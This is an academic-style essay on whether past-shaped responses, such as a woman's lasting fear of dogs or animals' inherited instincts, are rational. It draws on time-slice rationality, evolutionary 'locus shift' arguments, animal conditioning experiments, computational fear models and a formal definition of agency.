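Other people can give an agent a reason to keep a fear it knows is groundless. Suppose the woman's friends keep their dogs away from her because they know she runs from every dog, and they would notice if she were pretending. If this saves her an average of *b* units per encounter, she loses 1 − *b* by always fleeing and 0.55 by fleeing only from danger, so always fleeing is better if *b* is more than 0.45. Her best available policy could then include running from a dog she knows is harmless, though Gauthier and Parfit would still disagree about whether it was rational to run.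 This reason doesn't apply to the spaniel across the road, because its owner is a stranger whose behaviour doesn't depend on her policy.

Without such effects on others, the case for the fear has to rest on limited computation or missing information. The information may be missing from the agent or from the process that shaped the agent. A warbler that can't tell whose chick it is feeding lacks the information itself. The cancer patient who can't face the ice cream knows that her drugs made her sick, but her ancestors never encountered chemotherapy, so natural selection could not have favoured an exception for it. Blaming food for nausea may be the best rule that selection could have produced from the information available, in which case the rule would be resource-rational under Lieder and Griffiths's second definition. Calling the patient's refusal rational as well means excusing her for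 ignoring something she knows on the grounds that her ancestors did not know it.

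## The present-standpoint view: only current evidence and aims count

Supporters of the present-standpoint view would not accept the patient's ancestry as an excuse, because they judge a response only by the evidence and aims the agent has at the time. Their main argument is that the past already counts as evidence, so appealing to it separately counts it twice. Suppose the woman had met 20 dogs by the age of six and one had bitten her, a rate of 5 per cent. That is above the 1 per cent at which crossing the road becomes worthwhile in the earlier example, so at six she was right to keep away. By forty she has passed about 10,000 dogs, or seen them pass other people, and she still knows of only one bite. The rate is now 1 in 10,000, so she should walk on. The bite counts for as much in this calculation as it did when she was six. Anyone who calls her fear rational relative to her childhood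 is ignoring the 9,980 dogs that came after the first 20.

Another argument concerns what an agent can use when she decides. Imagine two women with the same beliefs, the same aims and the same vivid memory of being bitten. One memory is real and the other is false, but neither woman can tell which she has by thinking about it. If it is rational for the woman who was bitten to cross the road, it seems just as rational for the other, because the real bite gives the first woman nothing she can use in deciding that the other lacks.

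### Time-slice rationality

The philosophers Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss have developed this idea into a general theory. A time-slice is a person at a single moment. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden claims that what an agent ought to believe at one time does not depend directly on what she believes at other times. He also claims that she should treat her past and expected future opinions as she would treat someone else's. Her old diary, for example, is useful to her in the same way as a well-informed stranger's notes.

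The theory conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. When a person learns *E*, her new probability for any hypothesis *H* should equal the probability she previously gave to *H* on the supposition that *E* was true:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P_{\text{old}}(H \mid E)$$

Hedden objects to this rule with an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. A traveller is going to Shangri La, and the guardians toss a fair coin to decide whether she goes by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, they will replace her memory of the journey with a false memory of mountains when she arrives. Suppose she goes by the mountains. On the way she is certain of her route because she can see it. Once she arrives, she has the same memory she would have had if she had gone by the sea, so she ought to think there is a one-half chance that she came by the mountains.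 But she has learned nothing new on arrival, so under the standard rule she should remain certain.

Hedden's replacement leaves out the old probabilities. The agent should start from the probabilities that it would be reasonable to hold with no evidence at all, and adjust them for all the evidence she has now:

$$P_{\text{now}}(H) = P(H \mid E_{\text{now}})$$

This gives one half for the traveller, as it should. Moss would keep the standard rule but reinterpret it. Jennifer Carr's *Don't Stop Believing* quotes Moss as calling it naive to read conditionalization as a rule about two different times.

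Hedden also argues from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys a woman's body in New York and builds an exact copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original, but we don't need to settle this to work out what the Los Angeles copy ought to believe, given her evidence. Hedden concludes that a rule of rationality should not depend on who someone used to be.

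### Forgetting and arbitrary changes of mind

The obvious objection is that people seem irrational if their opinions change for no reason. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who favours four different interpretations of quantum mechanics between breakfast and teatime, although he learns nothing new in that time. Each opinion might look acceptable by itself, so the fault seems to lie in the changes.

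Hedden replies that the opinions can't all be acceptable, because any body of evidence supports exactly one set of beliefs, a claim known as Uniqueness. Since Frank's evidence stays the same, at most one of his opinions that day can be acceptable, and Hedden can fault him without a rule about changing one's mind. Many philosophers reject Uniqueness. To them Hedden gives a weaker answer, that it is irrational at any given time to be disposed to drop one's opinions arbitrarily.

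Frank's habit could also lose him money. David Lewis showed that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who plans to break the standard rule. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a dog will growl, and a 75 per cent chance that it is dangerous if it does. But if it growls, she will be only 65 per cent sure that it is dangerous. The bookmaker offers her two bets now and a third only if the dog growls.

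| Her winnings in dollars | No growl | Growls and is dangerous | Growls and is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 0 | +25 | −75 |
| Bet 2 | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| Bet 3 | not offered | −35 | +65 |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

She considers each bet fair when it is offered, so she will accept it if the bookmaker adds a cent. She then loses about $5 whatever happens. Hedden answers that two people with different opinions can jointly lose money in the same way without either being irrational. Only someone who already thinks a person is more obliged to agree with her earlier self than with a stranger will take the loss as proof of irrationality.

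Forgetting is harder for the theory because it changes the evidence itself. Carr imagines a man with firm views on whether capital punishment deters crime. He reads a study that counts against them, involuntarily loses all memory of it, and remains as confident as before. Carr considers this a standard example of irrationality. Hedden would call it irrational to ignore evidence one still has, but only unfortunate to lose it. He says the same even when a prejudice caused the loss, provided the prejudice has since gone. Carr also describes an agent whose beliefs are randomly replaced every minute, so that she says she comes from Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. If her beliefs are coherent and fit her evidence at each moment, a time-slice theorist has to call her ideally rational.

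Uniqueness may not even handle Frank's case. In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) points out that if Frank's evidence consists of what he believes or knows, it will change whenever his beliefs do. If it consists only of what he is experiencing now, it is too thin to support most of what anyone believes. Podgorski compares Hedden's argument to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. An arrow can move even though it doesn't move at any single instant, and reasoning can likewise be rational or irrational even though it takes time. In the later *Rational Delay*, Podgorski argues that human attitudes always lag a little behind new reasons. That could defend a woman who jumps before she has recognised the spaniel, but hardly one who has kept crossing the road for thirty-four years.

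Hedden has since allowed that there may be rules for reasoning, but only because good reasoning tends to lead to better beliefs at particular times. Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, tests this view with Professor Lucky, who forms her beliefs at random but, by an enormous fluke, always believes what her evidence supports. If having the right beliefs is all that ultimately matters, she lacks nothing, yet Lenman thinks she is plainly not rational.

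Some of these objections give the past a role. *About Time (and Place and Memory)*, a defence of the time-slice view, discusses two diners described by the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Each wants to leave a 20 per cent tip. One correctly works out a tip of $3.10 on a bill of $15.50. The other makes a mistake and gets the same figure for a bill of $13.50. Both then forget the bill, and nothing in their present states of mind distinguishes them. Kelly thinks only the first is justified. The time-slice theorist can answer that if $3.10 now seems right to both diners, both have the same support for it.

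Kacelnik's chess player could be in a similar position. Suppose one player avoids an opening because she once proved that it loses, and another because of a past toothache, and both have forgotten everything except that the opening is bad. On Hedden's view they are now equally rational, while on Kelly's the first is better placed because of the proof she can no longer recall. Kelly's verdict seems more natural, at least if we are judging the players as well as their beliefs.

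But it doesn't help the woman. Carr proposes that an agent should change her beliefs only in response to new evidence, and the woman has had thirty-four years of it. If rationality extends over time, her beliefs must take into account every dog she has seen, including any she has forgotten.

### The locus shift

Appeals to natural selection rely on events from before the agent was born, which she never had evidence about. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014), in *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, argue that these appeals depend on a locus shift, because they credit the individual with a rationality that belongs to the process that shaped her.

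They first argue that something without intentions cannot be rational. A falling rock, for example, does not rationally obey the law of gravity. Natural selection has no intentions either, but it produces designs that look as if someone had thought of good reasons for them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls these reasons "free-floating rationales" because they explain the design even though nobody had them in mind.

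An individual that benefits from such a design deserves no credit for it. Some cicadas emerge every 17 years. Because 17 is a prime number, a predator with a five-year cycle can meet them only once every 85 years, whereas it could meet them every time if they emerged every 15. We don't credit the cicadas with skill at arithmetic, or a person with intelligence for having an effective immune system.

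The design also doesn't excuse an individual's mistakes. People may be prone to superstition because overlooking a real cause did their ancestors more harm than imagining a false one. But a man who thinks black cats bring bad luck has no evidence for it, so his belief is irrational. Explaining where the tendency came from gives him no new reason to hold it.

What benefits an agent's genes may harm the agent. A honeybee that stings an intruder may die, but selection favours stinging because it protects her sisters, who carry many of the same genes. If we called the sting rational because of what it achieved, we would be judging the bee by a goal that does not benefit her.

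The argument removes a defence, but it doesn't prove that any particular response is irrational. Boudry and colleagues say that neither "rational" nor "irrational" applies to creatures running on automatic pilot, as the warbler may be. The people they call irrational had information they could have used but didn't.

### Seat belts and distorted beliefs

Careful behaviour can come from accurate beliefs. Drivers fasten their seat belts even though they don't expect to crash, because wearing a belt is a slight nuisance and going through the windscreen is a disaster. Error management rests on the same calculation, but a driver can do this one herself, so she deserves the credit for it. Boudry and colleagues contrast her with someone whose caution comes from a distorted belief. A driver who buckled up because he was convinced that he would crash on every trip would be just as safe, but his belief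 would be irrational.

An observer who saw only the behaviour could not tell whether beliefs or values drove it. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson made this point about error management in 2010, and Boudry and colleagues build on it. A person who puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent and the harm at 100 units has as much reason to flee as a person who is certain of an attack but expects only 5 units of harm. Infinitely many other combinations of belief and value would produce the same behaviour. Researchers who find a cautious bias in behaviour therefore haven't yet found a bias in belief. They could test for one by offering an even-odds bet that an attack will come, which the first person should refuse and the second should accept.

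The woman resembles neither driver, because her belief about the spaniel is probably accurate and yet it doesn't support her caution.

### The ecological rationalists' reply

Defenders of ecological rationality answer that their critics use the wrong standard. Polonioli (2015), in *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?*, summarises their position as the view that we should judge people by how well they achieve their goals, given the limits of their minds and surroundings, rather than by whether they obey the rules of logic and probability. Simple rules can do surprisingly well on this test. With the recognition heuristic, Americans have judged the relative sizes of German cities better than Germans, who have heard of too many cities to use it. *Blame the Norm*, by Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, cites a similar result in which a portfolio of companies that passers-by recognised did better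 than the experts.

Boudry and colleagues accept these results but deny that they count against the ordinary rules. Recognition works only if famous cities tend to be large and fame is a better guide to size than whatever else the person knows. Researchers use ordinary statistics to find out when this is so. Similarly, an engineer building robots for a distant planet might give them simple rules that suit it. The robots would not need to understand the planet, but the engineer would have chosen the rules by careful calculation.

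The reply is stronger if Boudry and colleagues require too much insight. A fielder catches a ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, and most fielders don't know they do this. Boudry and colleagues would call the catch neither rational nor irrational, which seems a little too strict. But they don't require knowledge of statistics. They count someone as rational if she can explain roughly why familiar names are a good guide and stops relying on them when she has reason to.

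They apply the same test to gambling. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that it is usually sensible to expect a run of one result to end, because many natural events, such as spells of rain, become more likely to end the longer they last. Boudry and colleagues agree that a person using an unfamiliar machine that produces black and white balls may reasonably look for patterns. But an experienced gambler at a roulette table knows that each spin is independent. Expecting a number because it is "overdue" may not be a fallacy in a world without casinos, they write, but "it is nevertheless a fallacy in a world with casinos". Both people have inherited the same habit of mind, but they deserve different verdicts because they now know different things.

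Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, suspects that the parties to such debates use "rational" in different senses, and sorts their arguments with Kacelnik's labels. Saying that superstition may be B-rational but not PP-rational does resolve some of the dispute. It leaves open whether B-rationality gives any support to PP-rationality, and on that question Boudry and colleagues seem to be right. Polonioli, who is sympathetic to judging people by their goals, adds that people often fail by that standard too.

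Boudry and colleagues do accept some defences of apparently irrational people. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most said that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gerd Gigerenzer replied that "probable" can also mean plausible, and that anyone would expect the description of Linda to be relevant to the question. Doctors who seem to ignore how rare a disease is have a similar defence. Their patients have usually come because of symptoms, so the rate in the whole population doesn't apply to them. When people in an experiment drew patients' names from an urn themselves, and so could see that the choice was random, they did take the rate into account.

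Researchers still argue about how far these errors disappear when the questions are clearer. But if the defences work, it is because of what the people had been told and could reasonably assume, not because of evolution. The same kind of defence applies to Garcia's rats avoiding the flavoured water, but not to the cancer patient refusing the ice cream.

Hedden rejects the appeal to the past, as do Boudry and colleagues, but they would disagree about another of Lenman's characters, Professor Instinct. He never reasons, but someone designed him so well that his instincts always give him the beliefs and decisions his evidence supports. Hedden apparently has to call him rational, while Boudry and colleagues would give the credit to his designer.

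### Fear that survives belief

Neither side of that disagreement deals directly with the woman's fear, since Hedden's theory is about beliefs and her beliefs may be rational. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant if it persists even though the person judges that there is no reason for it. Their usual example is someone who believes that flying is safe but is terrified on every flight.

Bennett Helm thinks such fear is irrational because being afraid of something already involves a kind of assent to its being dangerous. The frightened passenger is therefore committed both to the flight's being dangerous and to its being safe, which is close to a contradiction. Michael Brady instead thinks the fear is irrational because it makes the passenger put effort into a question she regards as settled. Fear holds her attention and makes her search for signs of danger, so she listens to every change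 in the engines.

Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet compare recalcitrant fear to a visual illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Nobody calls that person irrational, because how the lines look to her is not a conclusion she has drawn. If fear is a way of perceiving danger, the passenger can likewise feel that the plane is dangerous and believe that it is safe without contradicting herself. Tappolet adds that emotions are easier to retrain than eyesight, which may be why we criticise them more readily.

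The comparison is convincing for the feeling but less so for what people do about it. A carpenter who knew about the illusion and still cut one board shorter because it looked longer would be making a mistake. Similarly, the woman can't help seeing the spaniel as menacing, but crossing the road is something she does. Tappolet's point about retraining suggests that she could have done something about the terror too.

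None of these arguments depends on how the fear began. The passenger might have survived a crash, seen a film about one, or inherited a fear of heights, and the conflict between the fear and the judgement would be the same. Supporters of the present-standpoint view take this as further evidence that the history explains the fear without affecting whether it is rational.

### Justification and excuse

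One can deny that the past justifies a response and still be reluctant to blame anyone for it. A shopper who pays with a forged banknote that she had no reason to suspect has done something people shouldn't do, but she has an excellent excuse. Timothy Williamson thinks philosophers often mistake such excuses for justifications. He holds that one should believe only what one knows. A person who is usually careful to do this may still be deceived, and will then believe what any careful person in her position would. He considers her belief excusable but not justified.

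Many philosophers would say that the deceived person is fully justified, since she did everything her evidence required. The fox's justification does not depend on which side of this argument is right, because its estimate is exactly what the facts it knows support. The fox would need an excuse only if it were certain that the environment was bad.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio explains such cases by the agent's dispositions. A disposition is good if it leads to good responses across a suitable range of situations, so it can still lead to a bad response in an unusual one. Most of us trust our eyes, and should, even though a convincing enough hologram will fool us. An agent who responds badly in such a case may be reasonable, because she responds as someone with a good disposition would. Parfit's point about useful motives still applies, since a good disposition does not make the bad response good.

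This suggests calling behaviour fitted to a past environment "reasonable but not rational". The phrase suits the cancer patient fairly well, because her disgust comes from a generally good disposition that misfires in an unusual situation. The fox is both reasonable and rational, and the warbler may be neither.

It fits the woman less well. Someone whose fears were properly sensitive to danger would have stopped fearing spaniels long before her ten-thousandth dog. Her excuse may instead be that she can't stop the fear at will and that treatment would mean facing what frightens her most. That would excuse her inability to respond well and make her less blameworthy, but it wouldn't make her response reasonable.

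Her defender could describe the disposition broadly, as a tendency to avoid animals that have hurt her, which has probably protected more people than it has harmed. It looks much worse when described narrowly, as a tendency to go on fearing dogs after thousands of harmless ones. The verdict also depends on which situations we judge it over. If we include the dangerous surroundings of her ancestors, we reintroduce the appeal to the past that Boudry and colleagues reject, now as part of the test for a good disposition.

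## Are fear responses goal-directed?

Asking whether the woman's fear comes from a good disposition assumes that fear can be rational or irrational. A sneeze can't be either, although it can be more or less useful. If her fear is like a sneeze, it has causes but serves no purpose of hers. But if she crosses the road to achieve something, we can ask whether her aim and beliefs make sense.

A goal-directed action depends on both what the agent expects it to cause and how much the agent currently values that outcome. A response can look purposeful without depending on either, so crossing the road may not be goal-directed even though it looks that way.

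### Testing for a goal

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. An experimenter can test whether its pressing depends on the value of the food by feeding the rat until it is full and then letting it back to the lever. The experimenter can test whether its pressing depends on what pressing causes by delivering the food whether or not the rat presses. If the rat presses less in both tests, it was pressing to get the food. If it keeps pressing just as much, it has a habit, a learned response that the sight of the lever triggers by itself.

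Avoidance is harder to test because success means nothing happens. A rat that runs from a warning light gets no sign that a shock would have followed. Animals often keep avoiding after the warning no longer frightens them, and some psychologists took this to show that avoidance was never goal-directed. Robert Bolles argued that avoidance was only an inborn flight reaction attached to a new cue. The neuroscientists Joseph LeDoux and Nathaniel Daw reply that many of the animals had trained for so long that a goal-directed action had probably become a habit.

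Just watching the woman on an ordinary street would not reveal whether her crossing is goal-directed, but similar tests would. If she still crossed the road when the spaniel wore a muzzle, she was probably not trying to prevent a bite, since the muzzle already did that. She might instead be crossing to end her terror. To test this, the owner could cross whenever she did, so that crossing took her no further from the dog. If she soon gave up crossing and turned back instead, crossing had been a goal-directed way of getting relief.

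### From reflexes to plans

LeDoux and Daw sort defensive behaviour into six categories, only three of which are goal-directed.

| Category | Example | Goal-directed? |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Flinching at a loud noise | No |
| Fixed reaction | Freezing | No |
| Habit | Avoidance that persists without evidence that harm would follow | No |
| Action learned from its outcome | Avoidance based on a history of harm | Yes |
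| Unconscious planning | Avoiding a danger by anticipating it without awareness | Yes |
| Conscious planning | Working out an escape because one feels afraid | Yes |

A startle reflex begins within 6 to 10 milliseconds of a loud noise, too soon for the agent to consider the consequences. Fixed reactions are slower and often involve the whole body, but a cue still triggers them automatically. Planning can produce responses that the agent has never tried in that situation. For example, someone who has always escaped danger by running may decide to swim when trapped on a riverbank.

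Experiments on rats support the distinction between freezing and avoidance. The two depend on different parts of the amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threats. Damage to its central nucleus stops rats from freezing at a learned warning and makes them better at learning to avoid shocks. So freezing did not help the rats avoid shocks in these experiments, and it probably hindered them.

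The woman could show several of these responses on one walk. She might flinch when the spaniel barks, cross the road out of habit, and plan a longer way home to avoid the park. She doesn't flinch for a reason, but she does take the detour for one, so only the detour can be criticised as a bad decision.

### Responses that defeat their own purpose

Some responses continue even when they prevent what they seem to be for. The best-known example involves food. In an experiment described in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, Brown and Jenkins lit a key shortly before giving pigeons grain. The pigeons didn't have to do anything to get the grain, but 68 of 70 pecked the key, most for the first time between the 20th and 40th trials.

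Williams and Williams then changed the rule so that pecking the key cancelled the grain, a procedure called omission training. A pigeon that pecked to get food should have stopped. According to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, which models the results, most of the pigeons kept pecking and lost many rewards. Only one collected more than 90 per cent of the available food.

The usual explanation is that the light stays attractive because food still follows it whenever the pigeon doesn't peck. If a pigeon pecks on 25 of 50 trials, it loses 25 rewards, but food follows the light on the other 25. If it stopped pecking altogether, the light would predict food perfectly and the pigeon would be even more tempted to peck it.

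In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared pigeons' pecking at a red key, which cancelled the food if pecked, with their pecking at a white key, where pecking made no difference. The pigeons were sensitive to the penalty, but it did not eliminate their pecking. The behaviour may therefore be partly goal-directed, with a Pavlovian response strong enough to interfere.

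There is similar evidence for fear. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* (Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan, 2016) cites an experiment in which animals could avoid a shock by pressing a bar. The stronger the shock, the less likely they were to press. If they had been acting only on the value of avoiding the shock, they should have pressed more.

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) built a runway in which chicks had to walk away from food to reach it. Forty hungry chicks first learned to eat from a cup. For half of them, the cup then moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. If a chick 10 cm from the cup walked 5 cm towards it, the cup moved 10 cm away and the gap grew to 15 cm. If the chick instead walked 5 cm away, the cup followed by 10 cm and the gap shrank to 5 cm. For the control chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they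 did, so they could reach it by walking towards it for longer than usual.

Each chick had 100 trials over ten days. The control chicks reached the food on 94 per cent of trials when all their visible surroundings moved with the cup, and on 99 per cent when only the cup moved. The other chicks reached it on only 22 and 35 per cent of trials respectively, and kept chasing the cup away. When Hershberger switched the mechanism off, every group succeeded on at least 96 per cent of trials.

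Hershberger concluded that the chicks had a goal, and that the sight of the cup did not simply make them run. On this account, a chick aims to make the cup loom larger in its view, and an automatic control loop moves its legs to achieve this. In normal surroundings, walking towards something always makes it loom larger. The runway reversed that relationship, and the loop could not adjust.

If Hershberger is right, a response can pass one of the two tests for a goal and fail the other. A chick that had eaten its fill would presumably lose interest in the cup, so the chase depends on the value of the food, but it hardly depends on what chasing achieves. An animal can thus pursue a current aim with a method that works only in the environment where the method arose.

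Two of the chicks found ways to behave differently. One, Chick No. 3, sidestepped along the runway with its head up, looking at a piece of glitter tape above the cup instead of the cup itself. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It had learned to avoid the sight that set off the chase rather than respond to it differently, because it still chased the cup away like the others if it stopped in the wrong place and lowered its head.

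Chick No. 6 sometimes walked past the cup in a similar way, but the moving cup hit it several times and it became afraid. It then tried to flee, but this was as futile as the other chicks' attempts to approach, because the cup followed when it ran away.

### Distance and control

Fear varies with circumstances in ways that often make sense. Rigoli and colleagues built a model in which a Pavlovian system and a goal-directed system work at the same time. The Pavlovian system learns how much harm usually follows a cue, and always pushes the animal towards the same reaction, such as freezing. The goal-directed system simulates each available action in turn, estimates its results, and usually picks the best action. It has more influence when the threat is distant and when the animal's actions affect the outcome.

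In the model, control over a particular threat is the difference in value between the best and worst actions. Suppose a shock has a value of −1. If pulling a chain prevents it 20 per cent of the time and nothing else ever does, the best action is worth −0.8 and the worst −1, so the difference is 0.2. If the shock fails to arrive 20 per cent of the time whatever the animal does, every action is worth −0.8 and the difference is zero. The animal then loses nothing by relying on a fixed reaction. When a predator is about to strike, the animal may also have no time to compare its options.

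But the same arrangement can keep an animal freezing when another action would be better. In one simulation, a rat could press a lever, pull a chain or do nothing, and freezing counted as doing nothing. After one cue, pressing the lever always prevented a shock, and the rat learned to press it. After another, pulling the chain prevented the shock 20 per cent of the time, while freezing never did. Pulling was still the best action, but the frequent shocks strengthened the urge to freeze, which led to more shocks.

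Experience in other environments can also affect whether a fear response is goal-directed. In a classic experiment on learned helplessness, some dogs could end shocks by pressing a lever, while others received the same shocks without any control over them. When the dogs were later put in a new setting where they could avoid shocks by jumping, only those that had previously had control learned to jump. Rigoli and colleagues reproduced this result in simulated animals by giving them a general belief about how much their actions matter. After 7,000 trials of uncontrollable shocks, a simulated animal froze in a new setting where pulling a chain prevented 90 per cent of the shocks. After only 500 such trials, it remained mostly goal-directed.

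The helpless animal acts on what it learned in the past. Its belief that it has no control would be useful if a lack of control in one place usually meant a lack of control in the next. But once this belief leads it to freeze, the animal may never find out that it has control in the new place.

The evidence for the model is incomplete. Experiments show that animals freeze more when a threat is close, but most gave the animals no useful action to take, so they couldn't show whether fear was displacing a plan. Even if the model is right, freezing isn't goal-directed. The animal's circumstances affect how much influence freezing has, but its freezing doesn't depend on expecting that to help.

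### Fear that fades as the world becomes predictable

Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, ask why an agent would benefit from a separate fear system. An agent that records rewards and punishments on a single scale can offset early pain with later gains, so it may accept a lot of harm while it explores. This is a poor strategy if the harm could kill it. A separate memory for punishment, which rewards cannot cancel out, could keep the agent cautious.

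In their model, an agent's tendency to take an action *a* combines two quantities:

$$\text{tendency}(a) = (1-\omega)\,Q(a) + \omega\,F(a)$$

*Q*(*a*) is the action's advantage as learned by the instrumental system, counting both rewards and punishments. *F*(*a*) is the influence of fear, which grows with the pain the agent expects and favours only withdrawal. The weight *ω* runs from 0, where fear has no influence, to 1, where only fear matters.

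Suppose approaching has an expected advantage of 2, withdrawing has an expected advantage of 0, and fear adds a push of 3 towards withdrawing. If *ω* is 0.6, approaching scores 0.8 and withdrawing scores 1.8, so the agent will probably withdraw. If *ω* falls to 0.2, approaching scores 1.6 and withdrawing scores 0.6, so the agent will probably approach, even though it expects just as much pain as before.

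Mahajan and colleagues compared agents with a fixed *ω* to agents whose *ω* depended on uncertainty:

$$\omega = \min(1,\ \kappa\Omega)$$

where *Ω* is a running average of how wrong the agent's recent predictions have been, and *κ* is a scaling factor. Fear therefore has most influence while the world keeps surprising the agent, and loses influence as the agent learns what to expect.

The agents moved through a simulated grid, where reaching the goal earned 1 point and each painful square lost 0.1. One move in ten went sideways by accident. Over 1,000 attempts, an agent with *ω* fixed at 0.5 suffered less pain than a fearless one but took more steps. At 0.9, fear was so strong that the agent had trouble finding the goal, and it did badly on both pain and speed. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the one fixed at 0.5, and much quicker. Its *ω* settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero,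 because the accidental moves never became predictable.

Another simulation used a T-shaped maze with a small reward on one side and a larger one beyond some painful squares on the other. The larger reward was slightly better even after allowing for the pain and the delay. A fearless agent went to each side about equally often. Agents with a strong fixed fear mostly avoided the painful side, which reduced their immediate pain but meant they learned little about the larger reward.

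These simulations show only that flexible fear can work well. Mahajan and colleagues searched for the settings that best balanced safety and speed in each environment, and they claim only that such settings exist. They also accept that a single instrumental system that is more sensitive to punishment might behave in much the same way.

In an experiment looking for flexible fear in people, 28 healthy volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets and met a series of jellyfish. On each of 240 trials, the participant either touched the jellyfish or pulled their hand back, and might then receive a painful electric shock. The jellyfish came in four colours. Touching was the correct response for one colour, and withdrawing was correct for another. The correct response led to a shock 20 per cent of the time and the wrong one 80 per cent. For the first half of the experiment, the other two colours gave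 shocks half the time whatever the participant did. Touching then became correct for one of them and withdrawing for the other.

Participants received 89 shocks on average, compared with an expected 120 for someone who guessed throughout and 66 for someone who always responded correctly, so they did learn. But the predicted bias towards withdrawing was not statistically significant in direct measures of their choices and reaction times. Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to noise, partly because they could not use their measure to distinguish fearful withdrawals from those participants made to see what would happen.

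The support for flexible fear comes from fitting models to people's choices. A model in which *ω* varied with uncertainty predicted the choices better than one with a fixed *ω*, even when the models also predicted reaction times. But the biggest improvement came from including a general preference for one response over the other, which for most people was a preference for touching.

This is modest evidence. Uncertainty fell for everyone during the experiment, so a bias that faded for another reason, such as growing familiarity with the task, might look similar. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would also include jellyfish that became less predictable.

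If this account is right, some anxiety may come from a failure to reduce fear once the world becomes predictable, rather than from too much fear to begin with. That would fit the woman's case, since she has known for years how spaniels behave. Fear would also have a useful role without being goal-directed, because withdrawal is the only response this system can prompt.

### Symptoms as hidden strategies

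Some psychotherapists think that symptoms like the woman's are much more purposeful than this. Ecker, Ticic and Hulley (2024), in *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, claim that most of the symptoms people bring to therapy come from emotional lessons they learned earlier, often in childhood, and no longer notice. For example, perfectionism seems necessary to someone who has learned that any mistake will bring shame and rejection, even if they consciously regard it as a problem. Ecker and colleagues object to calling such lessons maladaptive, because they made sense in the circumstances where the person learned them.

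Ecker and colleagues describe a man who was full of anxiety and self-doubt at work. In therapy, he imagined speaking confidently at a meeting and found that he expected people to hate him for it. He had grown up with a domineering father and had learned to associate confidence with being like his father. His self-doubt kept him from speaking confidently, so it protected him from a rejection he didn't know he expected. His anxiety about work stopped once that expectation no longer felt true. Ecker and colleagues attribute this change to memory reconsolidation, a process by which the brain can revise a stored memory.

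On this account, the man's self-doubt was goal-directed and continued because he still believed it was necessary. The woman's fear might have a similar explanation. Perhaps she learned at six that dogs bite when she lets her guard down, and she still expects this, though she can't put it into words. Staying afraid would then seem to her a way to stay safe.

The book's 26 case examples can't establish this. Ecker and colleagues chose them to illustrate successful treatment, and without a comparison group, we can't tell how many similar people would have improved anyway, or with a therapist who held a different theory. The therapist and client also work out the hidden lesson together, so a client might accept a plausible but false story and feel better because of the therapist's attention or because the story made the problem less frightening. A better test would randomly assign some clients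 to work on the lesson that seemed to fit their symptom and others to an equally plausible one that didn't.

Ecker and colleagues allow some exceptions, such as depression caused by an underactive thyroid. Even if they are right about the woman, and her crossing makes sense given her hidden belief about dogs, that belief would still be unjustified.

### Agents that would adapt

Computer scientists have tried to define goal-directedness without relying on what an agent feels or can report. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe stops the water, but it would not change shape if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

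Their main example is a mouse on an icy grid of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can go left or right, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. Heading right then has a 0.3 chance of success and heading left has 0.7. A mouse that knows about the change and switches to the left passes the test.

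Hershberger gave his chicks much the same test. He reversed the effect of walking and gave them 100 trials to learn this, but most kept walking the wrong way. Their approach to the cup was therefore not an agent's behaviour in this sense, at least over ten days.

A fixed fear fails the test in the same way. If dogs began to chase anyone who moved away and ignore anyone who stood still, an animal that always fled would keep fleeing and get bitten more often. If the woman knew about the change, she might force herself to stand still. Her crossing would then pass the test, even if her terror still failed it.

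The answer can change if we include the process that created the response. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a device that cooled the room, the existing thermostat would still switch the device on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. They also say that when a machine learns by trial and error and then stops learning, the finished policy generally isn't an agent, but the system that trains it is.

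Natural selection could play the same role for an inherited fear. If fleeing attracted predators for long enough, animals that stood still would leave more descendants, and the species might come to freeze instead. This would require animals to differ in how readily they fled and their young to inherit the difference. The dunnock, which still accepts cuckoo eggs that look nothing like its own, may show how slow such a change can be.

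This makes the objection about a locus shift more precise. An inherited fear may be part of a system that adapts, but that system includes generations of ancestors and the selection that acted on them. We can't conclude that a single frightened animal would adapt, just as we can't conclude that a thermostat on a wall would.

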